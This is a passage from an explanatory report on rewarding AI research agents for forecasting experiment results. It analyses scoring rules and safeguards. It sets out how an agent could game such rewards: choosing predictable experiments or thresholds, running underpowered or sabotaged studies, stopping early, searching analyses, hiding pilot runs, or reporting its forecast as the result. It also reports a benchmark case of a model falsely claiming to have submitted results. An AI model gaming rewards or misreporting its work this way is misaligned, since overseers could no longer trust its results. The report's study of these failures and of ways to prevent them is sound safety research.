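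Training can correct many probabilities at once when they share the same error. If a model is too optimistic by 10 percentage points about everything, developers can detect this with a few hundred results from any mix of experiments. They may need a few hundred results for each kind of experiment if the model misjudges ten kinds in ten different ways. This may help explain why, in EDB-Bio, calibration carried over to new fields but discrimination had to be learned in each one.

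Igoe and colleagues' data were already public, so each answer cost almost nothing. When an agent forecasts new experiments, somebody has to pay for every result. Suppose each experiment costs $100 in computing. For comparison, the researchers who carried out new machine-learning ideas in Wen and colleagues' study spent an average of 103 hours on each:

| Purpose | Results | Cost at $100 each | Time at 103 hours each |
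|---|---|---|---|
| Telling 0.6 from 0.7 | 340 | $34,000 | 35,000 hours |
| Ye and colleagues' training | 1,028 | about $103,000 | 106,000 hours |
| Igoe and colleagues' Ibis0, Brier reward, no reasoning | at least 16,800 | about $1.7 million | 1.7 million hours |

At the researchers' pace, distinguishing 0.6 from 0.7 would take one person about 17 years of full-time work. Agents may be far faster, and the reward is practical if an experiment takes a few minutes on one computer. For experiments that take days or need a laboratory, developers would probably have to train mostly on past results and use the agent's own experiments mainly to check whether the skill carries over to them.

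## Rewarding forecasts when the agent chooses the experiment

In the training studies, someone other than the model chose the questions. An AI research agent proposes its own experiments, so it can also raise its reward by picking ones that are easy to forecast, and a proper scoring rule does not prevent this.

### Predictable experiments earn the most

Take the reward 1 − (*p* − *θ*)² again. An agent that honestly states its belief *p* expects a Brier penalty of *p*(1 − *p*), so its expected reward is

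$$1-p(1-p)$$

The average score is lowest when *p* is 0.5 and rises towards 1 as the result becomes more certain in either direction. Suppose an agent is 98% sure that a language model will improve with ten times more training data, but has no idea whether a new optimizer will beat the old one. The agent would score 0.980 on average if it chose the data experiment, but only 0.750 if it chose the optimizer experiment.

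The data experiment also teaches almost nothing. Write *X* for whether some hypothesis is true, *Y* for the yes-or-no result, and *H* for entropy, the uncertainty in bits. *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the average uncertainty about the hypothesis that remains after seeing the result, so the result conveys *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*) bits. The uncertainty about *X* and *Y* together equals *H*(*Y*) + *H*(*X* | *Y*), because one can learn the result first and the hypothesis second. It also equals *H*(*X*) + *H*(*Y* | *X*), because one can learn them in the other order. Setting the two sums equal and rearranging gives

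$$H(X)-H(X\mid Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)\le H(Y)$$

The inequality holds because *H*(*Y* | *X*), the uncertainty about the result that remains once the hypothesis is settled, cannot be negative. A result therefore can't convey more about any hypothesis than the uncertainty of the result itself:

| Probability of the event | Expected reward | Most the result can convey |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 1.00 bit |
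| 0.7 | 0.790 | 0.88 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.910 | 0.47 bits |
| 0.98 | 0.980 | 0.14 bits |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.01 bits |

The right-hand column is only a ceiling. A coin toss has a full bit of uncertainty and conveys nothing about optimizers.

The ceiling also applies only to the yes-or-no event, and researchers who look at the full measurements may learn much more. The agent can therefore earn the reward in a subtler way, by proposing a good experiment but forecasting an event with a predictable outcome, such as whether accuracy will exceed 10% when everyone expects between 60% and 80%. A predictable failure earns just as much, so the agent could also choose an impossible threshold and forecast a 2% chance of exceeding it.

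The agents in Kanke's study were not rewarded for their forecasts, but the results suggest that such a reward would favour the experiments the agents themselves thought least worth running. The event occurred for 47% of the experiments that agents ranked first and 29% of those they ranked last. Always stating those rates would earn 0.751 on the top choices and 0.794 on the bottom ones. Whether the event occurred was also a poor guide to what people could learn from an experiment. Among sound experiments, the reviewing models found informative evidence in half of those where the event did not occur, and inconclusive evidence in a fifth of those where it did.

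Rewarding agreement between prediction and result may also discourage agents from following up anomalies. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the example of a material that performs much worse in the laboratory than in simulation. A system that maximizes agreement between simulation and experiment might discard the material, even though the mismatch could help improve the simulation.

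A developer could avoid the bias towards easy questions by training only the forecasts. For instance, GRPO could compare only forecasts of the same experiment. The difficulty of the question would then cancel out, provided that the agent received none of the reward for proposing the experiment. But the reward would then not directly train the agent to choose experiments, which was its main purpose.

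### Paying a forecaster to do research

Economists have studied a related problem, in which a client pays a forecaster who has to spend effort to learn anything. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, describe an investor who wants an analyst's probability that a project will succeed. They point out that a proper scoring rule makes honest reporting the analyst's best strategy but may not pay enough to make the research worthwhile.

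One rule they discuss is the same Brier reward multiplied by 100. Suppose the analyst starts with a belief of 0.5, and research would move it to 0.75 or 0.25 with equal chance. The analyst expects a reward of 75 without the research and 81.25 with it. If the research costs more than 6.25, a self-interested analyst will skip it and honestly report 0.5.

Liu and Saona credit Li and colleagues with finding the rule that gives the strongest incentive to investigate when payments must stay within fixed limits and the analyst cares only about the average payment. Under this rule, a graph of the expected payment against the analyst's belief is a V with its lowest point at the starting belief. For a starting belief of 0.5 and payments between 0 and 100, such a rule pays 100 if the analyst names the outcome that happens and nothing otherwise. The analyst now expects 50 without research and 75 with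 it, so the research is worth 25, four times as much as before. But the rule rewards only naming the right outcome, so the analyst has no reason to say 0.75 rather than 0.99. A developer may therefore have to accept somewhat less precise probabilities to get a stronger incentive to investigate.

Neither rule solves the problem of easy questions. Under the Brier reward, an analyst who could replace the project with one whose outcome is 98% certain would expect a reward of 98 without doing any research, compared with 81.25 for investigating the original project.

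Some models give the forecaster more choice. According to Liu and Saona, Hartline and colleagues let the forecaster choose among tasks with different costs, and Whitmeyer and Zhang allow any kind of evidence, at a price. *Provably Efficient Algorithm for Best Scoring Rule Identification* (Wang, Li and Wang, 2025) studies a manager who hires an expert to assess an advertising strategy. The expert picks the research method with the highest expected payment after costs. The manager sees the method but not its cost, and learns over many rounds which scoring rule works best. Getting twice as close to the best rule takes roughly four times as many rounds.

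In these models, the client has already decided what to find out. Developers want a research agent to help decide that, so they need a reward that still works when the question changes. The V-shaped rule may help them design one, because its rewards depend on the forecaster's starting belief.

### Subtracting a reference model's score

If another model can also predict that more data will help, the agent's forecast shows no special judgment. A developer could ask this reference model for its own probability *r* and subtract its log score from the agent's. The agent then receives log₂(*p*/*r*) if the event occurs and log₂[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*)] if it does not. An honest agent expects

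$$D(p\,\|\,r)=p\log_2\frac{p}{r}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-r}$$

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the agent and the reference agree and positive otherwise. The agent still does best by reporting the probabilities it believes, as it does when a market price's score is subtracted.

| Agent's belief | Reference's forecast | Expected reward |
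|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.9 | 0.07 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.53 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.74 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 bits |

The near-certain result now earns little reward, because the reference also predicted it. Disagreeing with the reference is rewarded only if the agent's forecast is more accurate. If an event has a 70% chance, an agent that forecasts 0.9 against a reference of 0.5 loses 0.10 bits on average, even though it was right to go above 0.5.

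This reward also has easy targets, because the reference may simply lack facts that the agent can look up. Suppose the reference has never seen the manual for a software package and gives a 50% chance that a setting is on by default. An agent that has read the manual can propose testing this, forecast 0.99 and expect a reward of 0.92 bits. A scientific insight that justifies moving from 0.5 to 0.7 on an open question would have an expected reward of only 0.12 bits. The agent would do better by collecting obscure facts than by thinking about science, much as a forecaster can beat an old market price by looking up a newer one.

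The developer could give the reference everything the agent has read, but that may leave the agent little reward to earn. In Kanke's study, a fresh copy of the same model forecast each experiment from only the original paper and the filed designs. In most cases the agents had also read the code or searched the literature, but their Brier score was only 0.006 better, which could easily be chance. The average forecast of six models scored 0.179, better than the agents' 0.192. If a developer had used that average as the reference, the agents' reward would have been slightly negative. Kanke notes that the set-up may partly explain these results, because each design had to be complete enough for a separate model to carry out.

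A perfect reference would not solve the problem either. The last row of the table describes an experiment whose result neither the agent nor the reference can predict. It may be the one a laboratory should run, but the expected reward for proposing it is zero.

### Rewarding surprise

A developer who wants agents to run experiments with uncertain results could reward surprise instead. In information theory, the surprise of a result is −log₂ of the probability that a forecaster gave it, so a result forecast at 50% has 1 bit of surprise and one forecast at 98% has 0.03 bits.

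The developer has to compute the surprise from a separate model's forecasts, or from probabilities that the agent can't distort. This reward is the log score with its sign reversed, so an agent that supplied its own forecasts could earn a higher reward by lying. If it believed an event had a 90% chance, it would average 0.47 bits of surprise by saying so, and nearly 6 bits by stating 1%.

Even with honest probabilities, the expected surprise is just the entropy of the result. This reverses the preference for predictable experiments, since a 50% event now earns 1 bit on average and a 98% event earns 0.14 bits. But a coin toss earns as much as a good experiment with an equally uncertain result. Noise is easy to find in machine learning, where the same training run gives slightly different scores with different random starting values. An agent could take a well-understood method, forecast whether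 its score will pass a threshold in the middle of that variation, and earn 1 bit every time.

Studies of curiosity in reinforcement learning describe the same problem. Curiosity rewards pay an agent for exploring, often by paying it for observations that it can't predict. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) imagine a machine with an alarm that will ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes:

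- Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, after which the display stays blank.
- Play reveals nothing about the alarm's future but keeps the display running, with colours that change at random.

The first observation carries 2 bits of surprise in either mode. After that, each new colour in play mode adds one bit, while a blank display adds nothing. Viteri and colleagues prove that an agent maximizing this reward always chooses play, however much it discounts later rewards. They credit Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter with noticing the attraction to noise in 2013. The proof covers agents that maximize the reward perfectly, so it doesn't show how quickly a language model would learn the same habit.

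One way to avoid rewarding noise is to measure surprise by how much a result changes beliefs about a hypothesis. A coin toss should not change anyone's belief about an optimizer, so it should receive no reward. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) uses this "Bayesian surprise" to guide a language model's search for hypotheses to test, though not to train the model. People found more of the resulting discoveries surprising than when the search followed a model's direct ratings of surprise, interest or usefulness. The method depends on the model updating its beliefs sensibly. In Igoe and colleagues' tests, untrained Qwen3 changed its beliefs too much, by a factor of about eight, and a model like that could report large surprises from noise.

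The beliefs also have to be updated with what the agent has already found. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, point out that *AutoDiscovery* measures surprise against fixed beliefs, whereas people's surprise depends on what they have learned so far. Ten versions of one discovery could therefore each count as a new surprise. Their method updates the beliefs during the search and avoids redundant hypotheses. It accumulated about 31% more surprise than the original search, measured against the updated beliefs.

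The way developers measure a change in belief can create another loophole. Viteri and colleagues describe a choice between learning four unknown yes-or-no facts at once and learning only three of them, one at a time. The 16 possible combinations start out equally likely. If the reward adds up the absolute changes in their probabilities, learning all four facts at once earns 1.875. Learning a single fact earns 1, so learning three separately earns 3, and the agent earns more by learning less. A research agent with this reward might split one good study into several small ones. Measuring the changes in bits removes the loophole, because learning four facts then earns 4 bits and learning three earns 3.

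### Rewarding expected information gain

Averaged over the possible results, a change in belief measured in bits is the expected information gain. Of the rewards considered here, it comes closest to what a developer wants. Take a hypothesis with a 50% chance of being true, and three possible experiments:

| Experiment | Chance of "yes" if the hypothesis is true | Chance of "yes" if it is false | Expected Brier reward | Expected surprise | Expected information gain |
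|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foregone conclusion | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.980 | 0.14 bits | 0 bits |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.750 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Real test | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.750 | 1 bit | 0.28 bits |

Only information gain separates the real test from the coin toss. It is also a form of reference subtraction. Suppose two forecasters have the same knowledge, except that one also knows whether the hypothesis is true. The other is the reference. For the real test, the informed forecaster gives a probability of 0.8 or 0.2, and the reference gives 0.5. The informed forecaster's log score is higher by 0.28 bits on average, which equals the expected information gain. Obscure facts from software manuals earn no reward, because the reference lacks only the knowledge of whether the hypothesis is true.

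Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, used this quantity as a training reward. Their task was the game Twenty Questions, in which a player identifies a hidden animal by asking questions such as whether it is a mammal. Training repeated these steps:

1. The model, a small version of Google's Gemma 4, read the questions and answers so far, reasoned about them and asked a new question.
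2. GPT-5 estimated how likely the answers "yes", "no" and "maybe" would be for each of 200 animals.
3. Software calculated how much the answer should narrow down the animals that were still plausible.
4. Reinforcement learning made questions with a higher expected gain, and the reasoning behind them, more likely.

After training on games about animals, the model solved more of them than the original did, and also more games about plants, celebrities and countries. Rewarding the expected gain generally worked better than rewarding the actual gain, because the expected gain does not depend on which answer happens to come up. Removing that luck is a big practical advantage over a forecast-based reward, which needs hundreds of results to tell a good forecaster from a slightly worse one.

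Kriz and colleagues also trained models on questions about diseases, then had them interview a simulated patient. A separate model diagnosed the patient from the answers. With the trained model's questions, it was right in 90 of 95 skin cases and 83 of 92 cases from other specialties, compared with 86 and 78 with the original model's questions. These gains are small enough to be due to chance.

### What information gain takes for granted

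Twenty Questions has a complete list of possible answers, and GPT-5 can answer many questions about animals accurately. In research, somebody has to supply the chance of each result if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. If the agent supplies these chances, it can make them up. Suppose the hypothesis is 50% likely, and the agent claims that a fair coin has a 98% chance of landing heads if the hypothesis is true and a 2% chance if it is false. The claimed information gain is 0.86 bits, but the real gain is zero. The agent's overall forecast for heads is still 50%, which is correct, so scoring that forecast cannot expose the false claim.

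The conditional forecasts are hard to check directly. A hypothesis is either true or false, so at most one of the two probabilities can ever be tested, and only if people eventually learn whether the hypothesis is true. Developers could check an agent's conditional forecasts on many old hypotheses that scientists have since settled, but that can't guarantee the agent will be honest about new ones.

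The probabilities could also come from a source other than the agent. Kriz and colleagues compared their model, which learned from GPT-5's estimates, with a rival method that uses the trained model's own estimates. Their model did better in three of the four categories and about as well in the fourth, celebrities. In *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026), a language model only suggests equations that might describe a system. Conventional software fits them to the data, calculates how plausible each one is and chooses the most informative next measurement. In a test on identical data, this fitting and selection reduced prediction errors to about a fifth of those Claude Opus 5.5 made when it predicted the results directly. The approach suits systems that an equation can describe, such as enzyme reactions, but not questions such as whether a new training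 method will help.

The agent also can't be allowed to choose the hypothesis. Every toss of a fair coin conveys one bit about the hypothesis "this coin will land heads", so an agent that writes its own hypotheses can make any noise count as information. Someone has to fix in advance which hypotheses matter and how much, because otherwise a bit about a trivial question counts as much as a bit about an important one.

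A badly chosen list of hypotheses can do lasting harm to a model trained on it. When Kriz and colleagues used a list containing only mammals, asking whether the animal was a mammal earned no reward, although it is an excellent question in the full game. The resulting model did worse on other animals than one with no training, and worse even on mammals than one trained on a broader list. Yuh and colleagues note that their measure of uncertainty likewise covers only the equations suggested so far, and that more data can't reveal an equation missing from the list. This limit matters because the most important discoveries in science often involve an explanation that nobody had listed.

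Information gain can also be a short-sighted reward. Building a better measuring instrument may provide no evidence about a hypothesis but make every later experiment more informative. Kriz and colleagues tested a similar case, a diagnosis task in which the first step revealed nothing useful by itself. A model rewarded for the information from two steps together identified the disease much more often than one rewarded for each step alone. Research projects take far more than two steps, and information gain becomes harder to calculate with each added step.

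### Do agents already choose informative experiments?

A brief search of preprints found no explicit proposal to reward research agents for forecasting experiments they chose themselves, though it did not cover blogs, forums or the news. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) lists benchmark scores and a language model's opinion, but not forecasts, as natural sources of reward for research agents. Several 2026 studies have tested how well agents without such training choose experiments.

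In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) gave ten models 200 simulated chemical reactions. In each one, a catalyst turned a starting material into a product by one of 20 known mechanisms. The model had five experiments to identify the mechanism. For each experiment, it chose the starting concentrations and received noisy measurements, along with a score for how well each mechanism fitted all the data so far.

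One comparison method spread its five experiments evenly over the possible concentrations. Another adapted to the scores but had no description of the mechanisms. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 identified the mechanism more often than either method. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 did about as well as the evenly spread experiments, and the other five models did worse. The test didn't include any of the models in Kanke's study, so newer models might do better.

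Software that estimated the information gain of each possible experiment was more accurate than any of the models, but it had an unfair advantage because it could simulate all 20 mechanisms before choosing. The result still agrees with Igoe and colleagues' finding that a trained estimator chose better when software did the calculation. Similarly, in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026), a shopping assistant that selected questions by information gain asked more informative ones than a language model prompted in the usual ways.

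Kuroki and colleagues also had language models grade the reasoning behind each choice. The weaker agents usually knew which mechanisms were still plausible but had trouble designing a test to distinguish them. In one case, two agents had narrowed the options to the same few mechanisms, one of which needs extra starting material to keep going. The agent with the higher grade proposed using too little starting material, which should stall the reaction under that mechanism but not under the main alternatives. The other agent chose to add product, which had little to do with the differences between the mechanisms.

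Telling nine of the models to reason through these steps raised the prediction grades of all nine. But their success at identifying mechanisms changed by between −5.5 and +4.5 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. A developer who rewarded the grades could therefore end up with agents that explain their experiments better without choosing better ones. *SciResearch-Eval* records how strongly the experiments an agent requests contradict the strongest wrong answer, so it doesn't rely on explanations. Its builders can measure this only because they know the right answer.

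Agents also have to decide when to repeat an experiment. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, gave five models a fixed number of noisy measurements to find the best of many candidates, such as variants of a protein. Three models spent most of their measurements retesting candidates they had already tried. On a computer-generated set of candidates, a fourth model trusted single readings too much, and all five chose a worse candidate than a basic scripted strategy did. When the models that retested too much were given a list of untried candidates, they retested less, and two of them chose much better on real protein data. A reward for accurate forecasts could make excessive retesting worse, because a candidate's next reading is usually easier to predict after several earlier ones.

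## Rewarding forecasts when the agent runs the experiment itself

Fixing the question in advance stops an agent from picking easy questions, but the agent may still decide how to answer it. A developer might ask whether a new teaching method raises test scores and let the agent choose how many pupils to test, how to analyse the data and what to report. Each of these choices can raise the agent's reward without improving its judgment.

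### Small studies are easier to forecast

Suppose the method really raises scores by 0.3 SD, and the agent forecasts whether a comparison of two equal groups will be statistically significant at the 5% level. With 10 pupils per group, the chance of a significant result is only about 10%. An agent that knows this forecasts 10% and has an expected Brier reward of 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91. With 175 pupils per group, the chance is 80% and the expected reward is 1 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.84. The agent therefore expects a higher reward from the study that will probably miss a real effect. To expect 0.91 from a study that will probably detect the effect, it would need about 234 pupils per group.

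In practice, the agent won't know whether the method works. The last two columns assume that the effect is equally likely to be 0.3 SD or zero, in which case 5% of studies are significant by chance:

| Pupils per group | Chance of significance if the effect is 0.3 SD | Expected reward if the agent knows the effect is 0.3 SD | Expected reward if the agent is unsure | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
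| 10 | 10% | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.007 bits |
| 85 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.21 bits |
| 175 | 80% | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.48 bits |
| 234 | 90% | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.62 bits |

For the unsure agent, every increase in sample size lowers the reward and raises the information gain. The agent therefore gets the highest reward by running the smallest study, which yields almost no information.

Besides using a small sample, the agent could weaken a study by using an unreliable test or trying the method for only a day. In machine learning, an agent that predicts a new optimizer will perform worse than the old one can make this nearly certain by not tuning the new optimizer's settings. A reviewer might take this for an ordinary mistake.

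### Getting the data to match the forecast

An agent that can stop a study whenever it likes doesn't even have to plan a small one. It can plan for 175 pupils per group, forecast "not significant" and stop after the first 10. Stopping early can also help an agent that forecasts a significant result. If the method has no effect, a single test comes out significant 5% of the time, but testing after each fifth of the data and stopping at the first significant result raises this to 14%.

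Flexible analysis gives the agent more control over the result. With no real effect, 90 independent analyses have a 99% chance of producing at least one significant result. Analyses of the same data usually overlap, so the agent would need more than 90, but it can run hundreds in minutes. It could then forecast a significant result with 99% confidence and expect a reward of 0.99. Checking calibration wouldn't expose the problem, because the agent would report a significant result about as often as it forecast.

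The agent could also run the experiment before forecasting its result. Suppose its initial forecast is 50%, which earns a reward of 0.75, and a secret pilot run agrees with the main result 90% of the time. If the agent then forecasts the pilot's result with 90% confidence, its expected reward rises to 0.91. In machine learning, a pilot with the same code and the same random starting values can reveal the result exactly. Pilots are good scientific practice, but the reward for a forecast made after an undeclared pilot is a poor measure of the agent's foresight.

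If results vary between runs, the agent can instead repeat the experiment and report only a run that matches its forecast. If each run has a 50% chance of matching, five runs give a 97% chance of at least one match. The easiest method is to report the forecast itself as the result. A scoring rule depends only on the forecast and the reported result, so an agent that controls both can always earn the maximum score.

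### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Even when the report is honest, stating a forecast may change the outcome. Researchers call this performative prediction. For example, a technician who reads that an experiment has a 90% chance of success might work harder to make it succeed.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, define a forecast as honest if it matches the forecaster's belief after accounting for the forecast's own influence. In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank's customers will rush to withdraw their money. Readers react to the forecast, and only forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% match the chance of a run that results. The expected Brier reward is 0.91 for forecasting 10% or 90% and 0.76 for forecasting 60%. But the AI does best by announcing that a run is certain. This exaggerated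 and harmful forecast raises the actual chance to 94.6% and earns an expected reward of 0.946.

Choosing a different proper scoring rule doesn't solve this in general. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every strictly proper rule, the forecaster can sometimes gain by being dishonest. With only two outcomes and a forecast that has limited influence, a specially designed rule can make the highest-scoring forecast as close to honest as one likes. This is impossible with three or more outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a similar two-outcome model and constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation.

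Sometimes no honest forecast exists, because announcing a forecast changes the outcome. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, imagine officials who impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid cases exceeds 50%. If distancing always works, a high forecast prevents the cases and a low one allows them, so every forecast is wrong. Asking for two forecasts, one with distancing and one without, solves this because neither changes what distancing does. But Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules still don't guarantee honest answers.

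One of their remedies is to score an estimate of the gap between the forecast and the true probability. This is possible for experiments that someone can repeat. With a forecast *p*, a true probability *q* and two independent results *y*₁ and *y*₂ (each 1 or 0),

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p-y_1)(p-y_2)\big]=(p-q)^2$$

An honest forecast has an expected penalty of zero whatever *q* is, so the agent would earn the same expected reward from the study with 10 pupils per group as from the one with 175. It would still have no reason to choose the better study.

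### Scoring two forecasters against each other

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) removes the incentive differently, by making forecasters compete. In one example, a hospital must decide whether to give patients extra care, which lowers their death rate from 90% to 20%.

A single forecaster gives the probability of death with and without extra care, and the hospital picks the option with the lower probability. Honest answers lead to extra care and an expected Brier reward of 0.84. If the forecaster states 90% without extra care and 95% with it, the hospital withholds the care and the expected reward rises to 0.91. Nobody discovers the lie, because the extra care was never given.

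Hudson's solution is to have at least two forecasters and subtract the other's score from each one's own (or the average of the others' scores, if there are more than two). With two forecasters and the Brier score, the first one expects

$$(p_2-q)^2-(p_1-q)^2$$

where *q* is the true probability under the option that the hospital chooses. The term *q*(1 − *q*), which made predictable outcomes pay more, has cancelled out because it affects both forecasters equally.

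In the main version of the theorem, the hospital must also judge each option by the most favourable forecast anyone gives. If one forecaster claims that 95% will die with extra care while the other honestly says 20%, the hospital gives the care and the liar expects to lose 0.56. If both lie, either can gain 0.56 by switching to the truth. Hudson proves that whenever neither forecaster can gain by changing only its own answers, the hospital makes the choice it would make if it knew the true probabilities, and the forecasts for that option are honest. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of competitive scoring can achieve this result.

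The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If one knows nothing and always forecasts 50%, its Brier reward is always 0.75, so subtracting it from the other forecaster's reward leaves that forecaster's incentive to lie unchanged. A blog post about the project, *safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, suggests using two copies of the same model. It expresses scepticism that any rule can guarantee honesty when forecasters have private information.

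Hudson also tested the method on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. A simulated decision-maker mostly chose the actions whose forecasts it ranked highest. Networks trained on their own scores learned to steer it towards predictable actions. Their forecasts became very accurate for the chosen actions but less accurate overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competitive scoring, accuracy rose for all actions and the decision-maker did better. This also held when the two forecasts differed slightly, which is some evidence that the method tolerates small disagreements. In a second experiment, competitive scoring reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned it. But nobody has shown that the method works on language models that have different information from each other.

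A laboratory could use joint scoring to choose between two experiments, as long as the forecasters don't run them. Suppose two forecasters both believe that a new optimizer has a 50% chance of beating the old one. If both report 50%, each expects a net score of zero. But if one of them runs the test, it can forecast certain failure and then sabotage the new optimizer. It scores 1 and its rival scores 0.75, so its net score is 0.25. In a comment on the blog post, a reader raises the similar case of a forecaster who bets on one candidate in an election and bribes the other to drop out. According to the reply, forecasters who can act on the world do have this incentive, but a purely predictive model can only make predictions. A research agent that runs its own experiments can also change their results.

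Companies that pay employees for forecasts could face the same problem. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, note that an internal market on whether a product will launch successfully may reward sabotage. They identify proper scoring rules that give forecasters no reason to act against the company's interests, but in the worst case, the cost of these rules relative to an ordinary one grows in proportion to the number of forecasters.

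### What agents report after an experiment

*SciResearch-Eval* tests agents that run their own experiments, but it scores what they report afterwards. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had nine models measure three thermal properties of a material. Each agent saw data from one heating experiment, designed up to four more, and fitted the results with a simulator. For each property, it reported a range it was 95% sure contained the true value. The "real" material was a more detailed simulation, so the graders knew the true values.

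In some tasks, the agent's simulator lacked a physical effect that mattered, such as a glued joint inside the sample. The table shows how the models, at their default settings, did on these tasks. The penalty combines the width of the ranges with how far they miss.

| Model | Ranges that contained the truth | Typical penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 0.020 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 0.037 |
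| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 0.75 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 20% | 1.76 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22% | 2.07 |

A forecaster could ignore the data and always give the benchmark's full range of conductivities, from 0.3 to 15 watts per metre-kelvin. Its penalty on conductivity would be 1.70, better than the last two models' averages. This comparison is rough because the models' averages also cover the other two properties.

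The best models designed better experiments. In one task, the material conducted heat better as it warmed up, which the simulator didn't allow for. GPT-6 Astra heated the sample gently, which kept the effect small, and reported a range of 0.68 to 0.72. The true conductivity was 0.70. Claude Opus 5.5 heated the sample strongly and reported 0.80 to 1.75. Telling the Claude 5.5 models to widen their ranges made no difference, but reasoning for much longer helped. At its second-highest effort setting, Opus gave ranges that contained the true value 97% of the time, though it wrote about 13 times as much.

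This scoring gives agents the opposite incentive to the forecast-based reward in the teaching example. A study with 175 pupils per group gives a 95% range about a quarter as wide as one with 10 per group, so the larger study earns the lower penalty. But the graders need to know the true value, which nobody knows in real research.

The agents also had to forecast a measurement that they could not run, with three times the permitted heating power and duration. GPT-6 Astra and the current Claude models gave a range that contained the result every time, even on tasks with missing physics. Claude Opus 5.5 did so despite getting many of the underlying properties wrong, which shows that a reward for successful forecasts could miss serious scientific errors. The ranges may have been wide, so these successes don't show that the forecasts were precise.

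*SciResearch-Eval* also found a clear case of misreporting. At its maximum effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5 reached a token limit in 33 of 198 runs and never submitted its results, but in 16 of those 33 runs it said it had. When the researchers doubled the limit, 22 of the 33 runs did submit, so the limit caused much of the failure to submit, but it doesn't excuse the false statements. The paper also cites the developers of The AI Scientist, an automated research system, who reported that it had invented results, including confidence intervals it had never computed. Neither example involved a forecast-based reward, and neither measures how often agents would falsify results to match a forecast. They are still good reasons not to reward an agent based on its own report.

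### Safeguards

A dated plan stops the agent from changing its forecast, its threshold for success or its main analysis after seeing the data. *SciResearch-Eval* used one to test a hint given to three Claude models, which described GPT-6 Astra's strategy for solving the tasks. The hint had already reduced the models' penalties by factors of 1.6 to 2.5, but this might have been specific to the tasks studied to write it. *SciResearch-Eval* therefore filed a plan with one main outcome before generating new tasks, and the hint reduced penalties on those by factors of 1.7 to 2.2. However, a date can't prove that the agent ran no earlier experiments, and an agent can also file a plan for a study that is too small, such as one with 10 pupils per group.

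Fixing the sample size and analysis in advance prevents the agent from stopping early or searching for a convenient result. A plan can still allow early stopping if it sets stricter thresholds for the early tests. Developers could also require an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, but they would have to decide how large an effect matters. If the agent could choose an effect of 1 SD, about 16 pupils per group would meet the requirement.

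If the software running the experiments logs every run and the agent can't edit the logs, developers can use them to find undeclared pilots and discarded results. In *SciResearch-Eval*, such a log showed that the submissions Opus claimed to have made did not exist. Developers could also show the logged pilots to a reference forecaster and subtract its score from the agent's, so that the agent earns nothing just for seeing them. But logs are much less useful for detecting deliberate sloppiness, because an untuned optimizer looks the same whether the agent was careless or trying to make the experiment fail.

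Having someone else run the experiment is the strongest of these safeguards. The agent then no longer collects the data or reports the result, and if whoever runs the experiment can't see the forecast, it can't influence them. Kanke's evaluation used a separate model in this way. Such a model must not share the forecaster's reward, or it would have the same incentive to cheat. The model also has to follow the agent's design, so someone else still needs to reject weak studies before they run.

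Running the experiment separately from the agent makes it harder for the agent to adapt along the way. This matters because the best models in *SciResearch-Eval* succeeded by designing experiments that suited their simulator. Developers could preserve some of the agent's ability to adapt by letting it see each result before it submits a new design and forecast for the next step.
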